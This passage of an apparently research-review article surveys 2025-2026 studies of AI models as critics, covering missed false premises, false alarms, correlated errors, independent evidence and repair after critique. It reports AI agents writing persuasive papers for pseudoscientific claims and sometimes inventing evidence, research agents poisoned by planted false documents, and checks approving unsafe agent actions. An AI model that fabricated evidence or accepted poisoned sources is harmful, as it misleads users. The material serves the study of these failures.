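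Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did no better overall (an average of 25.9%, against 25.3% for the others), although they did better on the harder kinds of flaw. They often worked at length on the flawed problems. On the easy ones, o3-mini's answers grew from an average of 328 tokens (fragments of words) to 1,279. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning identified the contradiction about Mariah's yarn and went back and forth over it before settling on 182 yards, but its answer gave a total without mentioning the contradiction. Chen and colleagues measured how often a model's reasoning identifies a flaw that its answer leaves out.

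Their own eleven models, which include much newer ones, had an average detection rate of 51.5%. Two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 lowered the average, scoring 19.1% and 22.7%. The other nine, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 53.8% and 60.0%. When a model detected a flaw, it usually explained it well, with localisation accuracy averaging 0.84 overall and about 0.9 for the newer models. Noticing flaws may not be the only difficulty, though, because the flaws that models notice are probably easier to explain than the ones they miss.

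Averages for the four groups of flaws varied much more than the scores of the newer models:

| Kind of flaw | Example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified: the request omits something that the choice depends on | A user asks which of two weight benches will hold "my weight and the plates", but gives no weight | 10.0% |
| Inconsistent: the request contradicts itself or the data | A user says that a restaurant is closed on Sundays, but the listing gives Sunday hours | 62.9% |
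| Beyond the system's limits | A user asks a system that can only recommend products to arrange a delivery | 67.2% |
| Unsupported: nothing in the data can settle it | A user wants an article that takes under three minutes to read, but the data has no reading times | 76.8% |

Detection would average about 68% without the underspecified requests, which make up 1,300 of the cases. Some of these "misses" are arguably good answers. In the weight-bench case, the catalogue lists a 600-pound limit for one bench and no limit for the other. A shop assistant who recommended the first would be giving sensible advice, but the test requires the system to point out the missing number. Still, 10% is very low, and the unstated assumption in the clinic forecast is a similar omission.

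Irrelevant detail made flaws harder for the models to handle. When Chen and colleagues removed everything unrelated to the flaw from the material supplied in 400 cases, the models' average composite score rose from 0.53 to 0.67. Correct but unimportant facts in a long report may also make a bad premise harder to handle, although the experiment did not test this with reports.

Longer reasoning did not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues sorted each model's responses into ten groups by reasoning length. Detection peaked at 62.9% in the seventh group and fell to 38.9% in the group with the longest reasoning. The share of complete critiques, which detected the flaw, diagnosed it fully and handled it well, fell from nearly 49% in the second-shortest group to 18% in the longest. The team calls this an overthinking penalty, but hard cases probably cause both long reasoning and failure.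 When the team adjusted for the model, the kind of flaw and the length of the material, detection levelled off with longer reasoning instead of falling, though the share of complete critiques still declined. Each response also had a limit of 6,000 tokens, and reasoning in the longest group used a median of 4,855, so some responses may have run out of room for a proper answer.

Scores vary much more on BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev with 100 nonsensical questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics, all phrased in real technical terms. According to Arena, a company that ranks AI models, models clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37%, yet on RPCBench they detected 58.0% and 60.0% of flaws. Both models were also among the three judges on BullshitBench, which is a reason for some caution, but favouritism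 is unlikely to explain a gap of 54 points. Recognising that a question makes no sense seems to be a different skill from comparing a request with a catalogue, so a good score on one test is weak evidence about the other.

### What makes models accept a premise

A false premise is usually in an analysis because the analysis needs it, as the clinic forecast needs its attendance figure. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested whether a premise gets less scrutiny when the analysis needs it.

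Madiraju took school arithmetic problems and added to each a question that the problem did not give enough information to answer. The question also included an invented fact. In one problem, Jones has 14 of some item, and the question asks for "the total in dollars". When the question adds that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replies that the problem contains no financial information. When it instead adds that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplies 14 by 3 and answers $42. The problem supports neither fact, but only the price makes a calculation possible.

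Across four models, the share of responses that called the question unanswerable was 8 to 30 percentage points lower with a usable fact than with a useless one, and the share that gave an answer was 9 to 37 points higher. Each comparison used 150 problems. To rule out an unfamiliar name as the cause, Madiraju ran each comparison both with facts about a person in the problem and with facts about someone else, and the difference appeared every time.

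Madiraju points out that accepting a premise can be legitimate. A person who writes "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" may be entitled to set the price, and working out what follows is the cooperative thing to do. Nobody told the models to reject facts missing from the original problem, so they did not fail a check they had been asked to make. The invented facts were also unsupported rather than false. The experiment shows only that models look for gaps mainly when they can't get an answer. This behavior is more worrying when the premise comes from a search result or another AI system, neither of which has any authority to stipulate facts.

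The models were small, with 2 to 26 billion parameters, and the gap in flagging narrowed with size. When the fact concerned a person in the problem, the gap fell from 30 points to 12 as the Gemma models got larger. It might disappear in even larger models. Madiraju also scored the responses by searching for phrases such as "cannot be determined" and checked only 40 by hand.

Two smaller experiments in the same work test premises that are wrong rather than unsupported. In one, Madiraju altered a number near the end of a worked solution and had the smallest Gemma model continue from there. The model reached the right answer 34.5% of the time. When Madiraju deleted the number instead, the model succeeded 97.9% of the time, because it detected the gap and recalculated the number. In the other experiment, Madiraju told the same model to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before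 responding. Its correct rejections of contradictory questions fell from 30% to 5%, and its accuracy on sound questions fell from 61% to 39%. This result comes from one prompt on one very small model, and it contrasts with PCBench, where an instruction to check for errors helped every model.

Madiraju also had the models judge whether the answers in worked solutions followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a necessary step, and some contained an invented fact. The models approved between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a missing step, though this was not always wrong, since a reader could often fill in the step. The largest model rejected 29% of the solutions with an invented fact and only 2% of the intact ones, so it could sometimes spot an invented fact but missed most of them.

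Users can also make a false premise harder to question by sounding sure of it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, studied about 13,000 true and false claims on health, science and general knowledge. Each claim had five queries, which differed in how strongly they presupposed the claim, or took it for granted. For the claim that antibiotics cure colds, the neutral query would ask whether they do, the second would suggest that they probably do, and the third would refer to evidence that they do. The fourth would request an article supporting the claim, and the fifth would demand one with citations.

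Averaged over all five strengths of wording, reasoning models left between 26% and 42% of the false claims unchallenged. With the strongest wording, the range was 37% to 70%. A response counted as a challenge only if it disagreed with the claim, so these figures include some answers that took no side. At the two strongest levels, the user also asks for a one-sided article, and a model that writes one may be following instructions rather than endorsing the claim, though the article would mislead readers either way. When Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses that supported false claims, they found invented evidence in about 12%, almost all in reply to these requests for articles.

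They compared each model with its reasoning switched on and with it switched off or turned down to a minimum. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, but part of the smallest Qwen model's apparent improvement at catching falsehoods was a greater readiness to disagree. With reasoning, it rejected 67% of false claims, up from 55%, but confirmed only 70% of true ones, down from 77%. The models date from 2025 and include Gemini 2.5 Pro but none of the leading models of December 2026.

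The most extreme version of this test uses research agents, AI systems that plan a study, run the analysis and write the paper. *PseudoBench* (2026) gave seven agents 200 pseudoscientific claims, including one about a perpetual motion machine, with supposed evidence for each, and had them write full papers. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7 and took between 3.5 and 14 minutes per paper. Few refused, and their "resistance" scores ranged from 15.4% to 27.4%.

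An AI judge scored each paper for its quality as a report, its agreement with the claim and its persuasiveness. Resistance is 100 minus the average of the three scores, so these percentages do not mean that agents resisted a quarter of the claims. A paper arguing for perpetual motion gets some resistance simply for being badly written, and a flawless paper refuting the idea could get no more than 67 because its full marks for quality lower its resistance score. The share of papers that abandoned or reversed the claim is a more direct measure, and it ranged from 1.5% to 13.4%.

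The researchers also instructed each agent to choose material and methods that favoured the claim, and not to "turn the task into an external truth-checking exercise". When they removed these instructions for one agent, OpenAI's Codex, the share of papers that abandoned the claim rose from 7.0% to 48.5%. The main results therefore mostly show that agents obey an instruction to argue for false claims. The results without these instructions are more informative about unprompted critique. Codex still kept at least part of the claim in about half of those papers, even though the researchers had selected claims that violate basic science.

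Agents were more likely to preserve false claims about physics, engineering and earth science than those about mathematics or mysticism. *PseudoBench* suggests this is because a direct calculation can disprove a false mathematical claim, and mystical claims do not sound scientific. A false claim about physics can build on familiar formulas and experiments, and there is often no quick way to refute it. Many doubtful premises in a market forecast also build on familiar material and are hard to refute quickly.

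### When a critic objects to true premises

A model could score 100% on any of these tests by objecting to everything, so researchers also need to test it on sound material. Chen and colleagues did so with 400 pairs of requests, each with a sound version and a flawed one. The eleven models objected to 0.55% of the sound requests and 49.45% of the flawed ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a weaker model that runs on users' own devices, found a similar pattern. The model answered 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises as though nothing were wrong, but refused only 0.7% of 150 sound questions. Without prompting, models object too rarely and seldom raise false alarms.

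That changes when somebody tells them to look for false premises. Li and colleagues compared answer lengths on the sound versions of their problems but did not count false alarms, so the improvement from 26% to 66% on PCBench may have come with an unmeasured increase in false alarms. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) measured false alarms on factual questions, comparing ordinary answering with several methods designed to catch false presuppositions. In most of these methods, a model lists what the question takes for granted, checks each item, and then answers. Others change the instructions or retrain the model.

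In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false presuppositions also "corrected" more true ones. To see which mattered more, Wang and colleagues estimated how common false presuppositions are. They read 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and judged that about 13 contained one. They then gave each method a score of 1 to 5 on questions with false presuppositions, *V*_F, and on questions with true ones, *V*_T, and weighted them accordingly:

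expected score = 0.13 × *V*_F + 0.87 × *V*_T.

By this measure, answering the question without any special check worked best. Having the model first decide whether the question contained a false presupposition worked worst on all four sets of questions.

Fact-checking was the weak point. Wang and colleagues gave the models a correct list of presuppositions, so the models only had to mark each one true or false. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96% of the false presuppositions but also 69% of the true ones. On a second set of questions, built from entries in the Wikidata database, it rejected 93.7% of the false ones and 23.7% of the true ones.

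As with the mathematical answers, a critic's precision here depends on how many premises are false to begin with. Let *b* be the share of premises that are false, *c* the share of false ones that the critic catches, and *r* the share of true ones that it wrongly rejects. Precision is then

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*r*).

If 13% of 1,000 premises were false, 130 would be false and 870 true. The table applies both sets of results for Gemini 3 Flash to this example.

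| | Cancer questions | Wikidata questions |
|---|---|---|
| False premises caught | 96% of 130 = 125 | 93.7% of 130 = 122 |
| True premises wrongly rejected | 69% of 870 = 600 | 23.7% of 870 = 206 |
| Total objections | 725 | 328 |
| Share of objections that are right | 17% | 37% |

A critic that rejected all 1,000 premises would be right 13% of the time. The critic on the left has a recall of 96%, but its objections are right only slightly more often than that. The critic on the right is useful if checking an objection takes little effort, but almost two-thirds of its objections would still be false alarms. It would have to reject no more than 14% of true premises for half of its objections to be right at the same recall.

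The 13% estimate comes from a small sample of people's questions to chatbots, and the share of false premises in an AI-written analysis could be quite different. Wang and colleagues expect false presuppositions to be more common in medicine and law, where people asking questions often lack background knowledge. If 25% of premises were false, the precision in the right-hand column would rise to 57%.

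A planted-flaw test can hide the problem of false alarms if half or more of its items are flawed. With equal numbers of true and false premises, the same two critics would have precisions of 58% and 80%. The unprompted models on RPCBench would do very well by precision alone, but they would miss about half of the flaws. If 13% of requests were flawed, their detection rate of 49.45% and false-alarm rate of 0.55% would give about 64 correct objections and 5 false alarms per 1,000 requests, a precision of 93%. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but they illustrate the choice between a critic that raises few objections, most of them correct, and one that catches nearly every flaw but also objects to many true premises.

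Web search made little difference to how often Gemini 3 Flash accepted true presuppositions. It accepted 32.8% of those about cancer without any documents and 31% with web search. On the Wikidata questions, search raised the figure from 74.0% to 76.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that models tend to reject whatever they can't verify. The test allowed only two verdicts, true or false. A critic that could also answer "I found no evidence either way", and that had to cite a source before calling a premise false, might avoid many of these mistaken rejections, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

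## Comparing critics: same model, second model, second source

A critic that makes the same mistakes as the generator will approve them. Someone who wants a more independent critic can change its conversation history, its training, its capability or the evidence it reads.

Experiments that use a second model as the critic often change both training and capability at once. The second model is usually stronger or weaker than the generator, so a better review does not prove that the difference in training helped.

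### A new conversation

Song's experiment with 30 pieces of work compared four ways for Claude Opus 4.6 to review them, with three runs of each. The first version reported that a fresh session beat the three alternatives. The second version withdraws most of that claim. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

| Reviewer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 28.6 |
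| Same session | 25.7 | 28.6 | 19.4 (excluded) | 27.1 |
| New session with the request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second pass | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 |

The fresh session came first only in run 1, the one run that the first version tested for significance. Song also excluded the third same-session run, in which 92% of the objections appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files and so may not have come from the model. Without that run, the fresh session's lead over an ordinary same-session review is 1.5 points and not significant, though it would have been significant had the run been included. The only difference that remains is the fresh session's lead over a second pass in the same session.

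Even the 1.5 points may be unrelated to the conversation history, because the fresh reviewer did not see the original request either. The new session that included the request but no history scored lower than the same-session review.

Runs that vary this much can easily mislead. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared ways of having AI review code on eight planted bugs, with three runs per bug. One method found the bug in 22 of 24 attempts and another in 14. If the attempts were independent, chance would produce such a gap less than 2% of the time. But a method that found a bug once usually found it every time, so the experiment had closer to eight independent results than 24. After correcting for this, Kwon put the figure at just over 6%, which is not significant by the usual standard. Two methods whose first step used identical instructions found 15 and 20 bugs in that step. Song's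 later analysis averages the runs for each piece of work, which avoids counting repeated runs as separate evidence.

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and a second copy criticises each draft. The critic keeps a record of its earlier reviews, which the system clears every three rounds. If a critic with history accepts a draft, a fresh critic must also accept it before the system returns the proof. On one of the ten research problems in the FirstProof competition, the critic with history accepted a draft seven times, and the fresh critic rejected it each time. The competition's referees judged the final submission incomplete, so the fresh critic was probably right.

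The comparison covers one problem, and only drafts that the critic with history had accepted, so it doesn't show which critic was more accurate overall. Critics in the same system also erred in both directions. On one problem, the critic rejected every draft of a solution that the referees accepted subject to minor revisions. On another, a critic accepted a proof relying on a technical claim that the cited references did not establish. When Schmitt and colleagues later gave this proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, it partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It identified the gap as serious after it was given a human solution. The model may have been deferring to the human solution, but it also now had something to compare the proof with.

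In a separate trial, researchers gave the system their own open problems, reviewed 21 of its attempts, and found that two solved an easier problem instead. Schmitt and colleagues point out that the critic is unlikely to catch this error because it shares the author's reading of the question. A fresh copy of the model may well read the question the same way.

### A different model

Song then tested outside reviewers in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, adding 540 sessions to the original 360. The reviewers were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind the leading models of December 2026. Song excluded 14 of these sessions because they crashed, timed out or gave unreadable output.

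Switching models made little difference to a single review. Given only the finished work, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.1%, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session, and the gap was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a different model from the one that produced the work, scored 27.0%, slightly lower than Claude.

Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result. One fresh-session review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). This 14-point difference is significant and seems to strongly support mixing models.

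However, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in its one review, as many as Claude found in two. For the 29 pieces of work where no session failed, Song could make a fairer comparison, between the mixed pair and two reviews by GPT-5.4. The two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gain of 4.1 points that is not significant (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). Much of the original 14-point gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude, rather than from its being a different model. The original 56.7% was also the best result for any mixed pair. Other mixed pairs found as few as 44.7% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

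The models seemed to miss somewhat different errors. Of the errors that at least one of two Claude sessions found, both found 52% on average. The figure was 46% for a Claude session paired with a GPT-5.4 session and 37% for one paired with a Gemini 2.5 Flash session. Some of this drop may reflect how many errors each model found. The outside models did worse than Claude on code but better on technical tutorials, where all six outside arrangements beat all four that used Claude.

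A second model can also introduce its own false premises. Song's automatic sorting attributed 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent. A critic trained before a product's launch could make the same mistake when reviewing a market report that mentions the product.

The scores are rough. A program matched objections to planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The work was in Korean, but in the first run Claude wrote 20 of its 30 fresh-session reviews in English, so the keyword matching may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

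### When two models make the same mistake

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and did so more often when both were accurate overall. On one of its sets of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

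*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure. When models answered a question about Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the correct answer, but that answer often lost the vote.

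Low correlation alone does not make a pair of critics safe. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

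Suppose each critic accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Using a less similar second critic, with a correlation of 0.26, only reduces this to 8.2%. Halving each critic's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 helps much more, reducing it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 openly available models, which are older or smaller than the leading models of December 2026. They used a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of classifier, this share rose slightly. Adding more models may not help much either. They cite Kohli (2026),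 in which nine leading models used as judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would.

They also describe a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. An evaluator gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If both models accept both claims, they share an error, even if the evaluator doesn't know which claim is false. The method can't detect a false belief that both models hold consistently, which is the more worrying kind of error in an analysis.

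Some evidence points the other way. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements. The models' errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. But this doesn't necessarily mean that the models can correct each other, because they also differed in strictness, and GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements. A strict judge tends to reject good work and a lenient one tends to approve bad work, so they will tend to err on different cases.

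Newer models show the same split. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models judge programs written by the same ten models. These included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are only slightly older than the leading models of December 2026. Each model reviewed 2,180 programs, half of them wrong, and the errors were the models' own rather than planted. On average, reviewers were right 53% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Seven reviewers, including all the Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs. The three GPT models caught more of the wrong programs but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones, so replacing a Claude reviewer with a GPT reviewer would mostly replace missed errors with false alarms.

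### A different source

One fact from an outside source can help when another opinion does not. In the same study, programming agents repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests in the next step without a message about the failures, and 28% to 60% after a message saying only that hidden tests had failed.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a formal account of the difference between another opinion and more evidence. Let Θ be the fact in question, *R* the existing reports and *Z* a new one. The new report adds nothing if

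*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0,

where *I* measures how much *Z* reveals about Θ to someone who already has *R*. If ten critics read the same annual report and each confirms the 80% attendance figure, the last nine add little. They might still notice something that the first one overlooked, but they cannot get beyond what the annual report contains. Bara also proves that the wording of the reports can't always settle whether they are independent, because identical reports can come from one source or from many.

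In Bara's simulation, a naive method combined reports as though each were new evidence and gave a range for the true value. The range contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports from a single source, because it became far too narrow. The problem disappeared when the number of reports stayed fixed and the number of separate sources rose to 16.

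*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) most directly compares the effects of new evidence and a new model. It studies AI agents that propose actions on computer systems, such as restarting a job or changing someone's access. Each action goes ahead only if two checks approve it. In one example, a database change needs the approval of someone who has since withdrawn it, but the agent read a copy of the records that still shows the approval.

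The first check always used the model Qwen3-4B and a second view of the agent's own source. For the second check, Zheng and colleagues varied both the model (Qwen3-4B or another small model, Phi-4-mini) and the source (the agent's or an independent one). The table shows the share of 849 unsafe proposals that both checks approved, and the results for two of the five faults.

| Fault | Same model, same source | New model, same source | Same model, new source | New model, new source |
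|---|---|---|---|---|
| All faults together | 74.2% | 62.9% | 33.3% | 22.9% |
| Only the shared source is out of date | 91.5% | 81.7% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| Every source is out of date | 87.4% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 41.4% |

Overall, using a new source reduced the approval of unsafe proposals by 41 percentage points, while using a new model reduced it by 11. Zheng and colleagues also replaced the models with simple programs designed to make independent errors. Two such programs approved 65.9% of the unsafe proposals when they shared a source and 22.8% when their sources were independent. Critics that make independent errors are therefore of limited use if they all read the same outdated record.

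A second source helps if it is right when the first is wrong. But in the bottom row every source is out of date, so the independent copy also lists the withdrawn approval as current, and the critic finds nothing to object to.

The 41.4% in that row is harder to explain, since the new model had no up-to-date evidence either. Phi-4-mini's general tendency to reject proposals may partly explain it. When it read the independent source, it also rejected 62.8% of safe proposals. Despite the apparent benefit of a new model, this tendency reduced the share of tasks completed safely. With an independent source, the system completed 45.3% of all tasks safely with one model but only 27.5% with two.

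These models are tiny by the standards of December 2026, and a critic also has to understand the evidence it receives. Zheng and colleagues ran a similar comparison on financial questions about tables of figures. Qwen3-4B approved 17% of the wrong answers when it read a corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one, while Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. They conclude that an independent source matters only if the critic is competent at the task.

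### A critic that searches the same polluted sources

Research agents search the web and write long reports, so a natural safeguard is to have a second agent search for evidence on each claim. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with false documents in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. For each of 100 research tasks, they invented a false conclusion, wrote convincing documents supporting it, and added them to the agent's search results. No report adopted the false conclusion without these documents. On average, 54.7% of reports adopted it with one document, 61.0% with three, and 58.3% with five.

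The checking agent then worked through the finished report as follows:

1. List the claims that matter to the report's conclusions.
2. For each claim, search for evidence in the same collection of sources, including the false documents.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it unsettled.
4. Keep supported claims, correct contradicted ones, and qualify or remove the rest.
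5. Return the revised report with its original structure.

In one task, the false documents describe a fictitious new setting in a chemistry program and state that 92% of research groups in the field have adopted it. Suppose a report recommends the setting. In step 2, the checking agent searches for it and may find another of the false documents, from a different invented institute. If so, that document looks like independent confirmation in step 3. The agent then keeps the false claim in step 4, even though it has followed the procedure correctly.

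The check still helped. Zhu and colleagues tested it on DeerFlow, an open-source research system, with three models, each of which also ran its own checking agent. Without any defence, 60% to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion. With the checking agent, 20% to 58% did. Instructing the original agent to verify important claims, and not to count repetition as confirmation, gave a range of 37% to 57%.

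Using both defences worked best for two of the models. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, 62% of reports adopted the false conclusion with both defences, compared with 57% and 58% when only one was used. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the checking agent found the false documents again and accepted them. This is plausible, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. They also didn't run the checking agent on clean sources, so the experiment can't separate the effect of bad evidence from the agent's own weaknesses.

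Some indirect evidence suggests that the sources mattered. Before the experiment, five models with web search, including the three in this test, had judged every document false. Zhu and colleagues had discarded or rewritten any document that did not get this unanimous verdict. They never published the documents online, so a web search could not have returned them as support. But the models also had an easier task in that screening, because they judged one document at a time and were looking specifically for falsehood.

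### Planted errors and disputed assumptions

Song's planted errors are a poor test of the main argument for a second model. According to Song's records, Claude deliberately inserted the errors into its own work in separate sessions, so a fresh copy of Claude might recognise them easily. A false premise in a real analysis is usually one that the generator accepts as true, and a fresh copy will probably accept it too. The experiment may therefore underestimate the value of a second model.

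The planted errors that most resemble hidden assumptions were among the hardest to find. Claude in a fresh session found 48% of factual errors, but only 13% of errors where the work ignored the conditions it would be used in and 19% of errors where something necessary was missing. GPT-5.4, which was also given the original request, found 58%, 26% and 21%, respectively.

Disputed assumptions also lack the answer keys that these experiments relied on. At the clinic, one critic might cite the appointment log and argue for 90% attendance next year, while another cites a survey of other clinics in which the effect of reminders faded after a few months. Both sources could be accurate and independent, and neither critic would have made an error. The manager would still have to decide how closely the clinic resembles the ones in the survey. A scoring system that marks each objection right or wrong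 can't measure how much the objections help with that decision.

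## What happens to an analysis after it is criticised

A valid objection improves an analysis only if the generator acts on it and gets the revision right. A false alarm does no harm if the generator ignores it. To find out what a critic achieves, researchers therefore have to compare the work before and after each objection. For a single answer, there are four possible outcomes:

- **Repair:** a wrong answer becomes right.
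- **Damage:** a right answer becomes wrong.
- **No change:** the answer stays as it was, right or wrong.
- **New error:** a different wrong answer replaces the first one.

Suppose a critic tells the clinic's generator that attendance is now 90%. If the generator recalculates and recommends a ninth clinician, that is a repair. If it adopts the 90% but mistakenly goes back to last year's 1,000 bookings, it gets 900 visits and still advises against hiring, which is a new error. If another critic then misreads the log and the generator responds by changing a correct forecast back to 80%, that is damage.

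### An experiment that followed every objection

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) counted these outcomes on 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, solved each problem once and got 52 right. Three models reviewed the solutions: Gemini itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Each reviewer either accepted a solution or rejected it with a written critique. After a rejection, Gemini revised its solution once in response to the critique.

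| | Gemini (self-review) | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 48 | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 52 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Repairs | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| New errors | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| No change to a wrong answer | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| No change to a right answer | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer is statistically significant, but the 6-point gain from self-review is not, nor is the difference between the two reviewers' final accuracies. The reviewers clearly differed in how often they rejected right answers. Gemini rejected 35% of its own, and gpt-oss-20b rejected 2%.

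Self-review found more of the wrong answers, but Gemini failed to correct most of those it rejected. If it had corrected all of them, its accuracy would have reached 90%. The same calculation gives 79% for gpt-oss-20b.

Gemini also ignored most of its own mistaken critiques. It rejected 18 correct answers but changed only three of them, all to wrong ones. In one case, it changed the correct answer of 17 to 7 after wrongly arguing in its review that 17 sets of three points could not give 17 distinct circles. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, its accuracy would have been 52 + 9 − 18 = 43%, lower than with no review. This is a worst case, since Gemini may have ignored the other 15 critiques because they were less convincing.

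*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) expresses the general relationship as a formula. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong before review. The critic flags a share *d* of the wrong answers, and revision repairs a share *s* of those. It also flags a share *f* of the right answers, and revision damages a share *h* of those. The share of wrong answers after review is

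*e*(1 − *ds*) + (1 − *e*)*fh*.

In Tanveer's self-review, the repair rate *ds* is 9/48 and the damage rate *fh* is 3/52, which leaves 42% of answers wrong. If a better generator started with only 10% wrong answers and the other rates stayed the same, review would repair about two answers in 100 and damage about five. The damage rate is based on three cases and would probably change with a better model, but the formula shows how a critic that helps a weak generator could harm a strong one.

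Tanveer presents the experiment as a pilot. It used one generator, one round of revision and one set of problems, and all the models are far behind the leading ones of December 2026. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. The provider's per-minute usage limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and these were counted as acceptances. The reviewers differed in both model family and ability, so the experiment can't separate the two effects, despite the paper's title. Gemini never tried again without a critique, so some of the repairs may have been lucky second attempts.

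### Why valid objections often fail

Tanveer cites an earlier finding that revisions are wrong 53% to 94% of the time after a reviewer flags an error. In *Detection Without Correction*, the source of that figure, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) gave five models questions in mathematics and science, then either told each model to review its own answer or had three copies of it debate. They counted every changed answer as a "detection", whatever the reason for the change. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, 53% to 94% of the changed answers were wrong. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often a model fails after a critic correctly identifies an error.

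Accuracy doesn't always fall when a high share of changed answers are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves the score the same. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated competition mathematics problems, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Nilayam and colleagues attribute much of the gain to majority voting.

They also report that fewer than 2% of changes began with a correct answer, which can't be true of every test. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 changed about 22% of its answers during self-review, and about a third of the new answers were right. Those corrections alone would have raised its accuracy by about 7 points, but its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%. Even if unreadable answers account for the two-point fall, GPT-4.1 must have changed about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

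A purer test of revision gives the model feedback that is nearly always right. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and on three Llama models. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer and explained the mistake without revealing that answer. For five of the nine kinds of question, it also had a worked solution. The tested model then tried again, for up to ten rounds.

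The explanations helped. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and every model levelled off below the accuracy it could have reached by using all the good feedback. On AIME, even the best models fell 15% to 25% short of that level.

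Jiang and colleagues then had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors that the two versions of Claude never fixed on four of the tests. Depending on the test, it attributed between 63% and 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude failed to use it. It attributed most of the others to poor feedback. The "feedback resistance" label is broad enough to include cases where a model accepts a correction and then miscalculates. The 100% figure is for AIME, which has only 30 problems, so it covers few errors.

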